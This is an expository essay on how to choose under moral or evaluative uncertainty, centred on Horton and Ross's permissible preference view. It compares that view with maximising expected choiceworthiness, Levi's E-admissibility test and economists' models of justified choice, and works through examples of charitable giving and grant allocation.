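# Choosing under evaluative uncertainty by permissible preferences

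## The problem and the rule in outline

Evaluative uncertainty is uncertainty about values or reasons rather than about ordinary facts. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, give an everyday case. Michael has £20. He can eat out at a nice restaurant, or he can eat at home and pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria. He knows every morally relevant fact about what the money could do, but not how strong his obligations to distant strangers are. He is therefore unsure whether he has to give the money away or may spend it on dinner.

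In *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference* (2025), Joe Horton and Jacob Ross propose a rule for choices like Michael's. In outline, an option is permissible if and only if it maximises expected utility relative to some permissible preferences. Most of the rule's parts come from decision theory, the study of how beliefs, preferences and choices fit together. Its best-known rival uses the same parts differently.

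### Facts, values and two standards

In *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, Podgorski uses three examples to distinguish uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about values. Penny, a poker player, does not know whether her opponent is bluffing, and Danny, a doctor, does not know whether a drug will cure his patient or kill him. Both are uncertain about facts. Ginny, who is deciding between chicken and falafel, is uncertain about values because she does not know whether animals have moral status.

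People cannot always tell what kind of doubt they have. MacAskill and Ord imagine a diner who is certain that she ought not to eat any animal that is a person, but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She has no idea whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what it takes to be a person. MacAskill and Ord think it would be bizarre if her decision depended on the answer, and conclude that both kinds of uncertainty should be treated the same way.

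Philosophers describe a state of mind like Ginny's by listing the evaluative theories she takes seriously and her credence in each. An evaluative theory is an account of how good, or how well supported by reasons, each option or outcome is. A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1.

Some philosophers deny that credences in evaluative theories bear on what anyone ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reports three arguments for this view. Brian Weatherson argues that a person who acts on such credences cares about rightness as such, when she should care about what makes acts right. Elizabeth Harman argues that if moral beliefs made this difference, ignorance of basic moral principles would be an excuse, and she thinks it isn't. Brian Hedden argues that a rule that takes moral beliefs into account would have to compare amounts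 of value across theories, and that nobody can do this.

Podgorski answers with a case. An honest angel who knows exactly what is good leaves Heloise a box and tells her that something good will happen if she opens it. Heloise works out that the box holds one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. She divides her credence evenly between two theories. On Theory A, releasing an azzip has a value of +1 and releasing a buzzip has a value of −2; on Theory B the values are reversed. Theory A happens to be true. Each creature has a probability of one half, so if only her factual uncertainty counts, opening the box has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 according to the true theory, and she should leave it shut. Yet Heloise is certain that opening it would be good. Most rules that do take account of evaluative uncertainty also have trouble with this case, but Podgorski finds a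 repair for them that has fairly few drawbacks, and none for the view that only factual uncertainty matters.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what a person under uncertainty morally ought to do from what it would be rational for her to do, given her moral commitments. Suppose that Michael cares nothing for strangers and buys the dinner. His choice fits his beliefs and preferences, so a critic may find no fault in his reasoning and still hold that his choice was morally impermissible. Conversely, if a man who has met all his obligations wants a quiet evening above all but books a table at the loudest restaurant in town, his choice is irrational but not immoral.

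### Preferences and expected utility

Most philosophers use "prefer" to mean judging one option more desirable or more choiceworthy than another. A utility function is a set of numbers that represents a coherent set of preferences, including preferences between risky prospects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses an example with three holidays to show where the numbers come from.

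A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ordering doesn't show whether she finds Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. We can find out by offering her a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varying the odds until she is indifferent. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, the lottery's expected utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. Because she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok, Bangkok also has a utility of 3/4.

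The zero point and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary. Utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff represent the same preferences as before, because each new number is four times the old one plus one. So a utility function doesn't measure how much the traveller cares in any absolute sense. Two people could share all her preferences even if one sees the options as ranging from torment to bliss and the other from bad to quite bad.

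Her utilities determine what she should choose by her own lights. If she is offered a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok, with a utility of 0.75, and a new lottery with a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 40 per cent chance of Amsterdam, she should take Bangkok, because the lottery's expected utility is only 0.6. A second traveller who ranks the cities in the same order but gives Bangkok a utility of 0.5 should take the lottery.

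Some preferences do not admit of such numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function can represent a person's preferences over lotteries, with the person as a maximiser of expected utility, exactly when those preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
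- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as desirable to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, then she likes a lottery between B and C at least as much as a lottery between A and C with the same odds.

Defenders of transitivity point out that a person who violates it can lose money through a series of trades, each of which she is happy to make. The case for completeness is weaker. Many philosophers think rationality does not require a person to compare every pair of options, and most decision theorists require only that she could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other conditions.

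Independence faces a famous counterexample from the economist Maurice Allais. Someone will draw one of a hundred tickets. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 of the tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. If both options instead pay nothing on those 66 tickets, many people prefer the gamble, although the change is the same for both. No utility function represents this pair of preferences, so a rule about maximising expected utility cannot use them as they stand.

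### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. The rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness treats evaluative theories much as expected utility theory treats states of the world: it ranks options by the value each theory gives them, weighted by credence in the theory. If P(T₁), …, P(Tₙ) are a person's credences in n theories, and c₁(A), …, cₙ(A) are the values that option A has on those theories, then

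EC(A) = P(T₁) × c₁(A) + P(T₂) × c₂(A) + … + P(Tₙ) × cₙ(A)

and she should choose an option for which this sum is highest. Ted Lockhart, Andrew Sepielli, MacAskill and Ord have all defended versions of the rule, and so did Ross himself in 2006.

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) considers a lottery winner who wants to give her money away. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, on which giving to the Malaria Consortium, a highly effective charity, would be far better than giving to her family. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory with special duties to relatives, on which giving to her family would be slightly better.

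| Option | Impartial theory (0.4) | Family theory (0.6) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria Consortium | 1,000 | 40 | 400 + 24 = 424 |
| Family | 10 | 60 | 4 + 36 = 40 |

The charity comes out well ahead, even though she thinks the family theory is more likely to be right. Supporters of the rule see this sensitivity to stakes as a merit, and compare it to wearing a seatbelt in case of an unlikely crash. But the sensitivity is strong enough that, with these values, the charity stays ahead as long as her credence in the impartial theory is above 20/1,010, or about 2 per cent.

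The result also depends on an exchange rate between theories, meaning how much a unit of value on one theory counts against a unit on another. Multiplying both numbers in the family column by 100 changes none of the family theory's comparisons, for the same reason that the traveller's utilities could run from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 1. But the charity now scores 400 + 2,400 = 2,800 and the family scores 4 + 3,600 = 3,604, so the recommendation switches to the family. Any multiplier above 33 has this effect. Makins calls this the scale problem, and argues that nothing within the theories shows how to calibrate one scale against the other.

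MacAskill and Ord accept part of this. They defend the rule only where every theory assigns measurable amounts of choiceworthiness and those amounts are comparable across theories. Elsewhere, they say, expected choiceworthiness is undefined. They think some comparisons are obvious. On their reading, Peter Singer's view that the affluent must give much of their income to the poor differs from common-sense morality only in how important giving is. The two views agree on how wrong it is to steal for gain, which provides a common measure. A theory like the Ten Commandments, Makins's example, fails the first condition because a list of commands provides no scale for measuring choiceworthiness.

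### The permissible preference view

Horton and Ross find three faults in the dominant views about choice under evaluative uncertainty. The views are overly demanding. They are incompatible with supererogatory acts, which are morally better than some permissible alternative but not required. And they do not apply to people who have some credence in an indeterminate evaluative theory, which leaves some comparisons between options without a definite answer.

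Horton and Ross propose instead that permissible options maximise expected utility relative to permissible preferences, which are the preferences that a given standard allows a person to have. The standard can be rational or moral, but it must be the same for the options and the preferences.

On the permissible preference view, an option is permissible if it comes top in the ranking given by at least one permissible utility function. There can be as many rankings as there are permissible utility functions, whereas a person who maximises expected choiceworthiness has a single ranking of her options.

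Suppose, purely for illustration, that two sets of preferences are permissible for the lottery winner: one uses the numbers in the table as they stand, and the other multiplies the family theory's numbers by a hundred. By the first set, giving to the charity is better, by 424 to 40. By the second, giving to her family is better, by 3,604 to 2,800. Both gifts are therefore permissible, and she does not have to find the one correct exchange rate between the theories before she acts. If only the first set were permissible, she would have to give to the charity, as the rival rule requires.

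The answer may well differ between the rational and moral standards. Makins describes a "Humean" position on which practical rationality is only a matter of serving one's ends, whatever they are. Almost any coherent preferences would then be rationally permissible, including complete indifference to strangers. Most moral standards would rule that indifference out. Michael's dinner could therefore be rationally permissible but morally impermissible, depending on what other preferences the moral standard allows him.

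The case for the view changed between its first presentations and its publication. PhilEvents' *Practical Reason and Permissible Preference* (2023) announced a talk at the Australian Catholic University in Melbourne on 16 March 2023, and the Australian National University (ANU) carried the same summary with Horton as the speaker. The talk was directed against the idea that a person should choose by the expected value of her options, given her credences in evaluative theories. According to the summary, all views of this kind face the problem of comparing value between theories, and some also face the problem of demandingness. The summary introduced the name "permissible preference view" for, roughly, the view that an option is permissible if and only if someone with permissible preferences could rationally choose it.

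The abstract of the 2025 article still lists demandingness among the objections to expected choiceworthiness, but it drops comparisons between theories and adds supererogation and indeterminate theories. Defenders of expected choiceworthiness will find the new list harder to answer with better comparisons alone. A convincing exchange rate between two theories would answer the main complaint of 2023, but it doesn't help with a theory that leaves its own comparisons open.

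The published wording is also more definite, replacing "could rationally choose" with maximising expected utility. The two formulations agree only if rational choice consists in maximising expected utility, which people who defend Allais's pattern of preferences as rational would deny. Horton and Ross also give the published view a wider scope, arguing that its implications are more plausible than those of its rivals under ordinary uncertainty too, where a person knows what matters and is unsure only of the facts. The two travellers are in that position. If both of their attitudes to Bangkok are permissible, then so are the sure trip and the lottery.

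## Applying the rule to a single choice

The lottery winner had two options and two permissible sets of preferences, so comparing a few totals settled what she may do. Larger problems are easier to handle in a fixed order. Horton and Ross state their rule in one sentence, and these steps are one way to carry it out:

1. List the options, the possible facts that would affect their outcomes, and the evaluative theories that the person takes seriously.
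2. Assign a credence to every combination of facts and theory, so that the credences add up to 1.
3. Fix the set of permissible utility functions. Each one gives every option a number for every combination of facts and theory.
4. For each utility function in the set, calculate the expected utility of every option and note which option, or options, come top.
5. Permit every option that comes top relative to at least one of these utility functions.

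In symbols, the expected utility of an option X relative to a utility function u is

EUᵤ(X) = the sum, over every combination of facts s and theory t, of P(s, t) × u(X, s, t)

and X is permissible if and only if there is some permissible u for which EUᵤ(X) is at least as great as EUᵤ(Y) for every available option Y. The credences stay fixed throughout. Only the utilities change from one calculation to the next.

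### A case with a compromise option

Suppose a trustee has one grant to award and three applicants. Project A restores a wetland, project B cleans a river that wildlife and villagers both use, and project C runs a clinic. The trustee knows what each project would achieve. She has a credence of 0.5 in a nature theory, on which only thriving ecosystems matter, and 0.5 in a human theory, on which only people's lives matter. Project A is worth 10 on the nature theory and 0 on the human theory. Project B is worth 4 on both, and project C is worth 0 on the nature theory and 10 on the human theory.

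These values lie on two separate scales. A utility function brings them together by giving the nature theory's stakes a weight w between 0 and 1, and the human theory's stakes a weight of 1 − w. Choosing w amounts to choosing an exchange rate between the theories. The expected utilities are then:

- Wetland (A): 0.5 × 10w + 0.5 × 0 = 5w
- River (B): 0.5 × 4w + 0.5 × 4(1 − w) = 2
- Clinic (C): 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10(1 − w) = 5(1 − w)

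Assume for now that every weight strictly between 0 and 1 is permissible. The river beats the wetland when w is below 0.4, and it beats the clinic when w is above 0.6. No weight meets both conditions, so the river is never best. The wetland is best when w is 0.5 or more, and the clinic is best when w is 0.5 or less. The trustee may therefore fund the wetland or the clinic, but not the river.

Now suppose a better design makes the river worth 6 on both theories, which raises its expected utility to 3. The river is then best for every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and all three projects are permissible.

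| Weight w on the nature theory | Wetland | Clinic | River worth 4 | River worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

The verdict on the river changes at a value of 5, halfway between the extremes. At w = 0.5, the wetland and the clinic each have an expected utility of 2.5, and at any other weight one of them has more. A compromise with the same value on both theories has an expected utility of half that value, so it needs a value of at least 5 to have the highest expected utility at even one weight.

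The same sum accounts for doubt about ordinary facts. Suppose the river is back at 4, and the wetland project has only a 60 per cent chance of success and is worth nothing if it fails. The wetland's expected utility drops to 0.5 × 0.6 × 10w = 3w. The river now beats the wetland when w is below 2/3 and still beats the clinic when w is above 0.6, so it is best between those weights. The river has become permissible although neither its value nor the trustee's credences about what matters have changed.

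Those credences have little effect unless the permissible weights are limited. If the trustee is 99 per cent sure of the nature theory, the clinic still ranks first for weights below 0.01, so she may fund it as long as weights that small are permissible. If only weights from 0.3 to 0.7 are permissible, she may fund either the wetland or the clinic when her credence in the nature theory is between 0.3 and 0.7, but she must fund the wetland when it is above 0.7 and the clinic when it is below 0.3.

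### Levi's test and unbeaten options

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a test with the same form in 1974. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, describes a person with a set of permissible probability functions and a set of permissible utility functions, who may combine any member of one set with any member of the other. An option is "E-admissible" if it maximises expected utility for at least one such pair, and a rational person chooses only E-admissible options.

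Levi lets probabilities vary as well as utilities. By "permissible" functions he means those that the person herself has not ruled out, whereas Horton and Ross use a rational or moral standard to decide which preferences are permissible. If the trustee has settled on w = 0.8, her own set has one member, so only the wetland is E-admissible. But on Horton and Ross's view the clinic is still morally permissible if some weight below 0.5 is morally permissible. The "someone with permissible preferences" in the talk summary that ANU published need not be the chooser.

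A weaker test permits every unbeaten option. An option is unbeaten if no single alternative is better than it under every permissible utility function. The economist Amartya Sen and the statistician Peter Walley have favoured tests of this kind, usually called "maximality". The river passes this test even when worth only 4, because the wetland is not better at weights below 0.4 and the clinic is not better at weights above 0.6.

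Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, pictures a set of probability functions as a committee with one member for each function, and a set of weights can be pictured the same way. On Levi's test, an option stays on the list if at least one member ranks it first. On the weaker test, an option leaves the list only if every member prefers the same alternative to it. The river fails Levi's test because no member of the trustee's committee ranks it first, but it passes the weaker test because the members do not all prefer the same alternative to it.

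Levi objects that the weaker test misses differences that matter. He imagines two gambles on rival hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, where every probability from 0 to 1 is permissible. A person can take either gamble or refuse both and get nothing. In the first version, each gamble wins $55 if its hypothesis is true and loses $45 otherwise, so it has a positive expected value if its hypothesis has a probability above 0.45. At least one of the hypotheses always does, so refusing is never best. In the second version, the win is $45 and the loss is $55. The hypothesis now needs a probability above 0.55, so refusing is best whenever both probabilities lie between 0.45 and 0.55. Levi's test forbids refusing in the first version but permits it in the second. The weaker test permits all three options in both versions, because it only compares options in pairs.

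The same loss of information occurs more generally. In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane give axioms for choosing exactly the options that are best for some probability and utility pair. They find that such choices distinguish any two different sets of probabilities. The weaker test sometimes gives the same results for sets that differ at their edges.

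There is also a more practical argument against the river. Suppose the trustee could toss a fair coin, funding the wetland on heads and the clinic on tails. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 5w + 0.5 × 5(1 − w) = 2.5 at every weight, while the river has only 2. So everyone with permissible preferences would rather toss the coin than fund the river. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a general result of this kind for sets of probabilities. Under mild conditions, if an option is not best under any permissible probability function, then some lottery over options that are each best under at least one such function does better than it under all of them. The weights enter the trustee's calculation just as probabilities would, so the same reasoning applies here.

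If people could always choose by lottery, the two tests would almost always give the same result, because the coin toss would be an option that beats the river. Levi thinks menus rarely contain every possible lottery. Bradley asks why an option's failure in a larger menu should count against it in the menu a person actually has. That seems a fair reply to the coin argument when the trustee has no coin, or when her rules forbid using one. The case against the river then has to rest on the principle that an option is permissible only if someone with permissible preferences could favour it over everything else on offer. The weaker test drops that principle, and so drops the main idea of the permissible preference view.

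A very cautious person might go further than the weaker test and insist on the river. If the permissible weights run from 0.3 to 0.7, the wetland and the clinic each have a worst-case expected utility of 1.5, while the river always has 2. Someone who follows the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case must therefore choose the river. Schervish and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that the three rules give three different answers.

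Read literally, Levi's test also admits options that at most tie for best. Bradley illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and another pays £1 if the next ten tosses all do. The ten-heads bet is worse unless the coin is certain to land heads or certain to land tails, in which case the bets are equally good. If those extreme probabilities are permissible, the ten-heads bet counts as best for some permissible probability. Bradley fixes this by discarding any option that is sometimes worse than a particular alternative and never better.

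The permissible preference view must be applied with the same care. Suppose that a weight of exactly 1 on the nature theory is permissible, and that another wetland project is worth 10 on the nature theory but −5 on the human theory because it poisons a village well. At w = 1, this project ties with the original wetland for first place, so the rule permits it. The trustee can add Bradley's filter, or she can exclude weights of 0 on any theory in which she has some credence. Bradley points out that the filter fails in cases close to this one. If the harmful project is worth 10.01 on the nature theory, it ranks first outright at weights above about 0.998, and only a limit on the permissible weights will rule it out.

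### Adding and removing options

Under the permissible preference view, an option that is permissible in one menu stays permissible when other options are removed, because any permissible utility function that ranks it at the top of the original menu also ranks it at the top of the smaller one. Bradley calls this property contraction consistency and shows its appeal with the example of a diner who picks chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, hears that the fish has run out, and switches to steak.

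The rule violates a condition that Bradley calls union consistency, which says that an option that is choiceworthy in each of two menus should be choiceworthy in the menu that combines them. The river, worth 4, is permissible when the wetland is the only alternative, because weights below 0.4 favour it, and when the clinic is the only alternative, because weights above 0.6 favour it. But it is impermissible when both alternatives are available.

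In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi (2006) gives an example in which Tony and George have to agree on what to do about the Iraq War. George ranks staying the course above a phased withdrawal, and a phased withdrawal above leaving at once. Tony has the opposite ranking. They value the possible consequences alike but disagree about how likely those consequences are. Levi sets each man's best option at 1 and his worst at 0. If the phased withdrawal scores below 0.5 for both, it is "second worst" and is prohibited in the three-way choice, although it is permitted against either alternative alone. If it scores at least 0.5 for both, all three options are permitted. The threshold of 5 out of 10 in the river example is the same halfway point.

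The second-best verdict depends on whether probabilities between George's and Tony's are also permissible. If only the two men's own probabilities are, the phased withdrawal is never best, however close to the top each of them ranks it. Levi argues that weighted averages of their probabilities must be permissible too, since an average preserves every comparison on which the two men agree. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane reject this requirement. The trustee faces the same question about weights. If 0.3 and 0.7 are permissible and nothing between them is, the river is impermissible even when it is worth 6. Its expected utility is then 3, which is less than the clinic's 3.5 at a weight of 0.3 and the wetland's 3.5 at 0.7.

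Bradley counts the failure of union consistency against Levi's test. If a diner would choose steak over fish and steak over chicken, it seems that she should choose steak when all three are available. This is convincing for a diner with a single ranking, because the two comparisons put steak at the top of it. But the river is preferred to the wetland and to the clinic on different rankings. At weights below 0.4 it ranks above the wetland but below the clinic, and at weights above 0.6 it ranks above the clinic but below the wetland. When all three projects are available, nobody with permissible preferences has a reason to pick the river, so the failure does not look like a defect for a single choice. It would be more worrying if one person relied on both comparisons in a series of choices.

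It does make the rule harder to apply. The trustee cannot determine what is permissible by comparing options in pairs, and if she forgets to list the clinic, she may wrongly conclude that the river is permissible. She can still work through a long list in batches, because an option that is best overall under some utility function is also best in its batch under that function. But she has to carry forward every permissible option from each batch. If she keeps only the river from a batch that also contains the wetland, and then compares it with the clinic, she may choose an option that is impermissible in the full menu.

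Another condition says that if two options are both permissible in a menu, then in any larger menu either both are permissible or neither is. The rule violates this condition too, because the wetland and the river are both permissible as a pair, but only the wetland remains permissible once the clinic is added. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, contraction consistency and this condition together imply, given suitable background assumptions, that a single complete ranking determines what is permissible. Anyone who thinks there are several permissible rankings should therefore expect the condition to fail.

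Bradley agrees that this failure is not a flaw when options are good in different ways, and borrows a comparison from the economist Robert Sugden, in which a fast car may beat a more manoeuvrable one in a two-car race but lose to it on a crowded track. The weaker test would not avoid the problem either. Suppose the trustee receives an application for an improved wetland project, worth 11 on the nature theory and 1 on the human theory. The improved project beats the original wetland at every weight, but not the clinic. Under both tests, then, the original wetland drops out and the clinic stays.

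When several options are permissible, the rule does not select one of them. Levi breaks the tie by choosing the E-admissible option with the best worst case. Bradley shows that this brings back the problem with the diner's chicken. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias. Bet t pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and bet u pays £3 either way. When only these two bets are available, both are E-admissible, and the tie-breaker selects u. A third bet, v, loses £1 on heads and pays £8 on tails. When v is also available, u is no longer E-admissible, because t or v has a higher expected payoff whatever the coin's bias. The tie-breaker then selects t, which has a better worst case than v. Adding v therefore moves the choice from u to t, although v is not chosen.

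### Models of justifiable choice

Several economists have modelled people who break ties by their own preferences, including preferences they would be ashamed to act on openly. In *Rationalization*, Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni (2013) model a person who has a preference and a set of rationales, which are stories about why some options are better than others. She picks the option she likes best among those that at least one rationale ranks first.

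Their example is a woman who would rather see a film than work, and would rather work than visit a relative in hospital. She has two rationales. One treats her work as pressing and ranks it first. The other treats it as not pressing and ranks the hospital first, the film second and work last. If she can only work or see the film, she sees the film, because the second rationale ranks it above work. If she can also visit the hospital, neither rationale ranks the film first. She can then justify only work or the hospital, and she chooses work, which she prefers. Adding the hospital visit changes her choice from the film to work, even though she does not make the visit.

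The model still rules out some behaviour. Suppose a person picks x when only x and y are available, and picks x again from a large menu. She cannot then pick y from a medium-sized menu that contains both and lies within the large one. Since she could justify x in the large menu, she could also justify it in the medium one, so picking y there would show that she prefers y to x. But if she could justify y in the medium menu, she could also justify it when only x and y are available, so picking x from that pair would show that she prefers x to y. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that the basic model requires only that such conflicts never occur. They also give a familiar example of behaviour that the model excludes. Someone who feels that it is rude to take the most comfortable chair can justify taking the second most comfortable one only while the best chair is free.

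Ridout (2021), in *Choosing for the Right Reasons*, replaces the loose rationales with full preferences, each of which ranks every option. This brings the model much closer to the permissible preference view. In Ridout's example, a selfish person who wants to look generous chooses between three payments:

- a 1/2 chance of $10 for herself
- a certain $6 for a charity
- a 1/4 chance of $24 for the charity

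She can justify choosing the gamble for herself over the certain $6 donation by claiming to like risk, and over the risky $24 donation by claiming to dislike risk. When both donations are available, neither excuse works, because someone who likes risk would choose the risky donation and someone who dislikes risk would choose the certain one.

A calculation confirms this. Suppose a generous person values a dollar for the charity as much as a dollar for herself, and that x dollars have a utility of x to the power r, where r is above 1 for people who like risk and below 1 for people who dislike it. She prefers the gamble to the certain donation only if r is above about 1.36, and to the risky donation only if r is below about 0.79. As with the river worth 4, some permissible preferences favor the gamble over one rival and others favor it over the other, but none favor it over both. Here, too,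 the failure of union consistency seems right, since adding the second donation removes the last generous reason for choosing the gamble.

The extra structure makes Ridout's model easier to refute. Suppose a person picks x from a menu of x, y and z, but picks y over x and z over x in pairs. Cherepanov and colleagues can accommodate this, because their version with a consistent underlying preference fits any choices among three options. Ridout's model cannot, because the person's choices would imply that she likes x least. She would then pick x from the full menu only if every justifiable preference ranked it alone at the top, and in that case she could not have justified picking y or z over it.

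Ridout's *A Model of Justification* (2020) collects experiments that fit the pattern. In a study by Christine Exley, people penalised risk when a donation was riskier than their own payment and favoured risk when their own payment was riskier, which no stable attitude to risk can explain. Michael Norton and colleagues asked people to choose between a man and a woman for a traditionally male job. People tended to choose the man whether he had more education and less experience or the reverse, and they cited whichever qualification favoured him. Uri Gneezy and colleagues offered bribes to people judging jokes or recommending investments. The bribes affected people's choices only if they knew about them before assessing the options.

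Emily Haisley and Roberto Weber found that people can also stop using an excuse. Their subjects could take a large prize and leave a stranger with a lottery between small prizes. They tended to take the large prize when the lottery's odds were unknown, and to share more equally when the odds were known. But when they chose directly between a lottery with known odds and one with unknown odds, they preferred the known odds. Subjects who had just made that direct choice tended not to use the unknown odds as an excuse.

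In the best-known experiment, which is also the hardest to interpret, Melvin Snyder and colleagues (1979) asked people to choose between two rooms, one of which had a person in a wheelchair. When both rooms showed the same film, people usually sat with the disabled person. When the films differed, they usually sat alone. These choices seem to show a prejudice that people act on only when they have an excuse, but Cherepanov and colleagues show that their model also fits the choices with a person who likes sitting with the disabled stranger. Ridout's model has a rule for selecting the most natural interpretation, and that rule selects prejudice. However, Ridout notes that the pattern combines the most common choices of different people, and that a population with ordinary, stable preferences could have produced it.

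These models describe what people do but don't settle which excuses are good. A stingy person who takes the gamble instead of giving $6 to charity makes the same choice that a generous person who loves risk would make. On the permissible preference view, if the generous person's preferences are morally permissible, so is the stingy person's gamble, even though stinginess is a bad reason for taking it.

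## Judging which preferences are permissible

So far, the permissible weights in the trustee's case have been assumptions, and changing them changed the verdicts. To apply the rule to a real choice, a person needs a standard for judging which preferences are permissible.

Horton and Ross judge options and preferences by the same standard, whether rational or moral. Using one standard for both doesn't determine which preferences meet it, or whether meeting it depends on which evaluative theory is true, on the chooser's evidence or on her credences.

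### Truth, evidence or credence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes fact-relative, evidence-relative and belief-relative assessments of acts, and the same distinction applies to preferences. Suppose that the nature theory is true and that only preferences matching the true theory are permissible. Every permissible utility function then gives the wetland 10, the river 4 and the clinic 0, even on the supposition that the human theory is right. The trustee must fund the wetland whatever her credences in the theories are, and she has no way to find this out. Only her doubts about ordinary facts could still affect what she ought to do. This is in effect the view of philosophers who deny that credences in evaluative theories bear on what anyone ought to do, and Podgorski's case of Heloise is just as awkward for it.

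Permissibility could depend instead on a truth about which weights are allowed. Perhaps anyone torn between two theories is permitted to give each a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, whichever is true. The trustee's credences then keep their role in the calculation, although she may be mistaken about the limits.

If permissibility depends on her credences instead, the trustee can usually work out what she may do, because she only has to consult her own opinions. But a trustee who is certain that the villagers downstream have no moral standing could then permissibly fund a project that poisons their well. Many people would agree that this choice fits her beliefs but deny that it is morally permissible.

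A standard based on evidence avoids this if the arguments she has encountered count heavily against her opinion of the villagers. It is harder to apply than a standard based on credence, since people misjudge what their evidence supports, but she can at least review the arguments.

Evidence may also affect which probabilities the calculation should use. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood assumes that some probability function should guide a rational person's thinking, but deliberately leaves open which one. Suppose the trustee's evidence supports a probability of 0.5 for each theory, but her love of marshes has raised her credence in the nature theory to 0.9. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, she must fund the wetland if the calculation uses her credences, but may fund either the wetland or the clinic if it uses the probabilities her evidence supports. So a person applying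 the rule must decide which probabilities to use as well as what makes preferences permissible.

### Three kinds of constraint

The mildest constraint is coherence. A trustee who prefers the wetland to the river, the river to the clinic and the clinic to the wetland fails it, and no utility function fits her preferences. Besides transitivity and independence, Wedgwood lists a condition called monotonicity. Suppose a woman would like to win a car and would also like to win a holiday, and tomorrow's weather makes no difference to how much she would enjoy either. She would rather win the car if it rains than if it stays dry, but has the opposite preference for the holiday. The first preference makes sense only if rain is more likely than dry weather, and the second only if it is less likely.

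Wedgwood separates these coherence conditions from "structure" conditions, which require a person to rank every pair of prospects in an infinite domain. He doubts humans could do this, because each preference takes up some of a finite mind's resources, and he thinks rationality cannot require the impossible. This is a further reason to require only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences coherently. Each way of filling them gives a different utility function, so one person may have a set of utility functions.

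Wedgwood begins with the idea that such a person may choose any option to which she prefers no alternative. From this he infers Levi's test, on which she may choose an option if and only if at least one of her utility functions ranks it top. This inference is safe only when there are two options, and the river worth 4 is a counterexample to it.

Requiring only that preferences be coherent rules out hardly any choices, because someone could coherently like almost any option best, however pointless it is. Under that requirement alone, a trustee who coherently preferred to burn the grant money would be allowed to do so.

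A stronger standard also requires preferences to respect whatever every theory with positive credence agrees on. Suppose the trustee prefers the original wetland project to the improved one because she likes the drawings in the original application. Her preferences may be coherent, but they fail this standard because both theories she takes seriously rank the improved project higher and neither values drawings.

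This constraint must be worded in terms of agreement across the combinations of facts and theory that the agent thinks possible, as Heloise's box shows. Opening it has an expected value of −0.5 on each of her theories taken separately. But she is certain that opening the box would be good, so the only combinations to which she gives positive credence are an azzip with Theory A true and a buzzip with Theory B true. Opening has a value of +1 in both. If Theory A's stakes have a weight of w and Theory B's a weight of 1 − w, the expected utility of opening is 0.5w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 whatever w is, so she must open it.

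Which options are permissible also depends on whether the constraint covers gambles. If it covers only the ranking of sure outcomes, a very cautious trustee could assign utilities of 0, 9 and 10 to values of 0, 4 and 10 on either theory. She would still rank outcomes as each theory does, but the river, worth 4, would have an expected utility of 9 for her, against 0.5 × 10 = 5 for the wetland or the clinic. The river would then be permissible, even though no weight could make it best.

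Suppose both theories also rank gambles by expected value, so that each ranks the coin toss between the wetland and the clinic above the river. If the trustee must respect this agreement too, she must prefer the toss to the river. The toss's expected utility is the average of the wetland's and the clinic's, so she must also prefer at least one of them to the river. The earlier verdict against the river therefore depends on taking each theory's attitude to risk as seriously as its ranking of outcomes.

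Some preferences pass both of these tests and still seem impermissible. A trustee might have a credence of 0.02 in a theory on which only members of her own religion matter, yet have preferences that follow that theory completely. Her preferences are coherent, and they never conflict with anything all her theories agree on, since one of those theories always supports them. A moral standard that excludes them must place a substantive limit on what people may care about. An example from Derek Parfit suggests that rationality may need such limits too. A man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Monday. On the Humean position, he may be fully rational.

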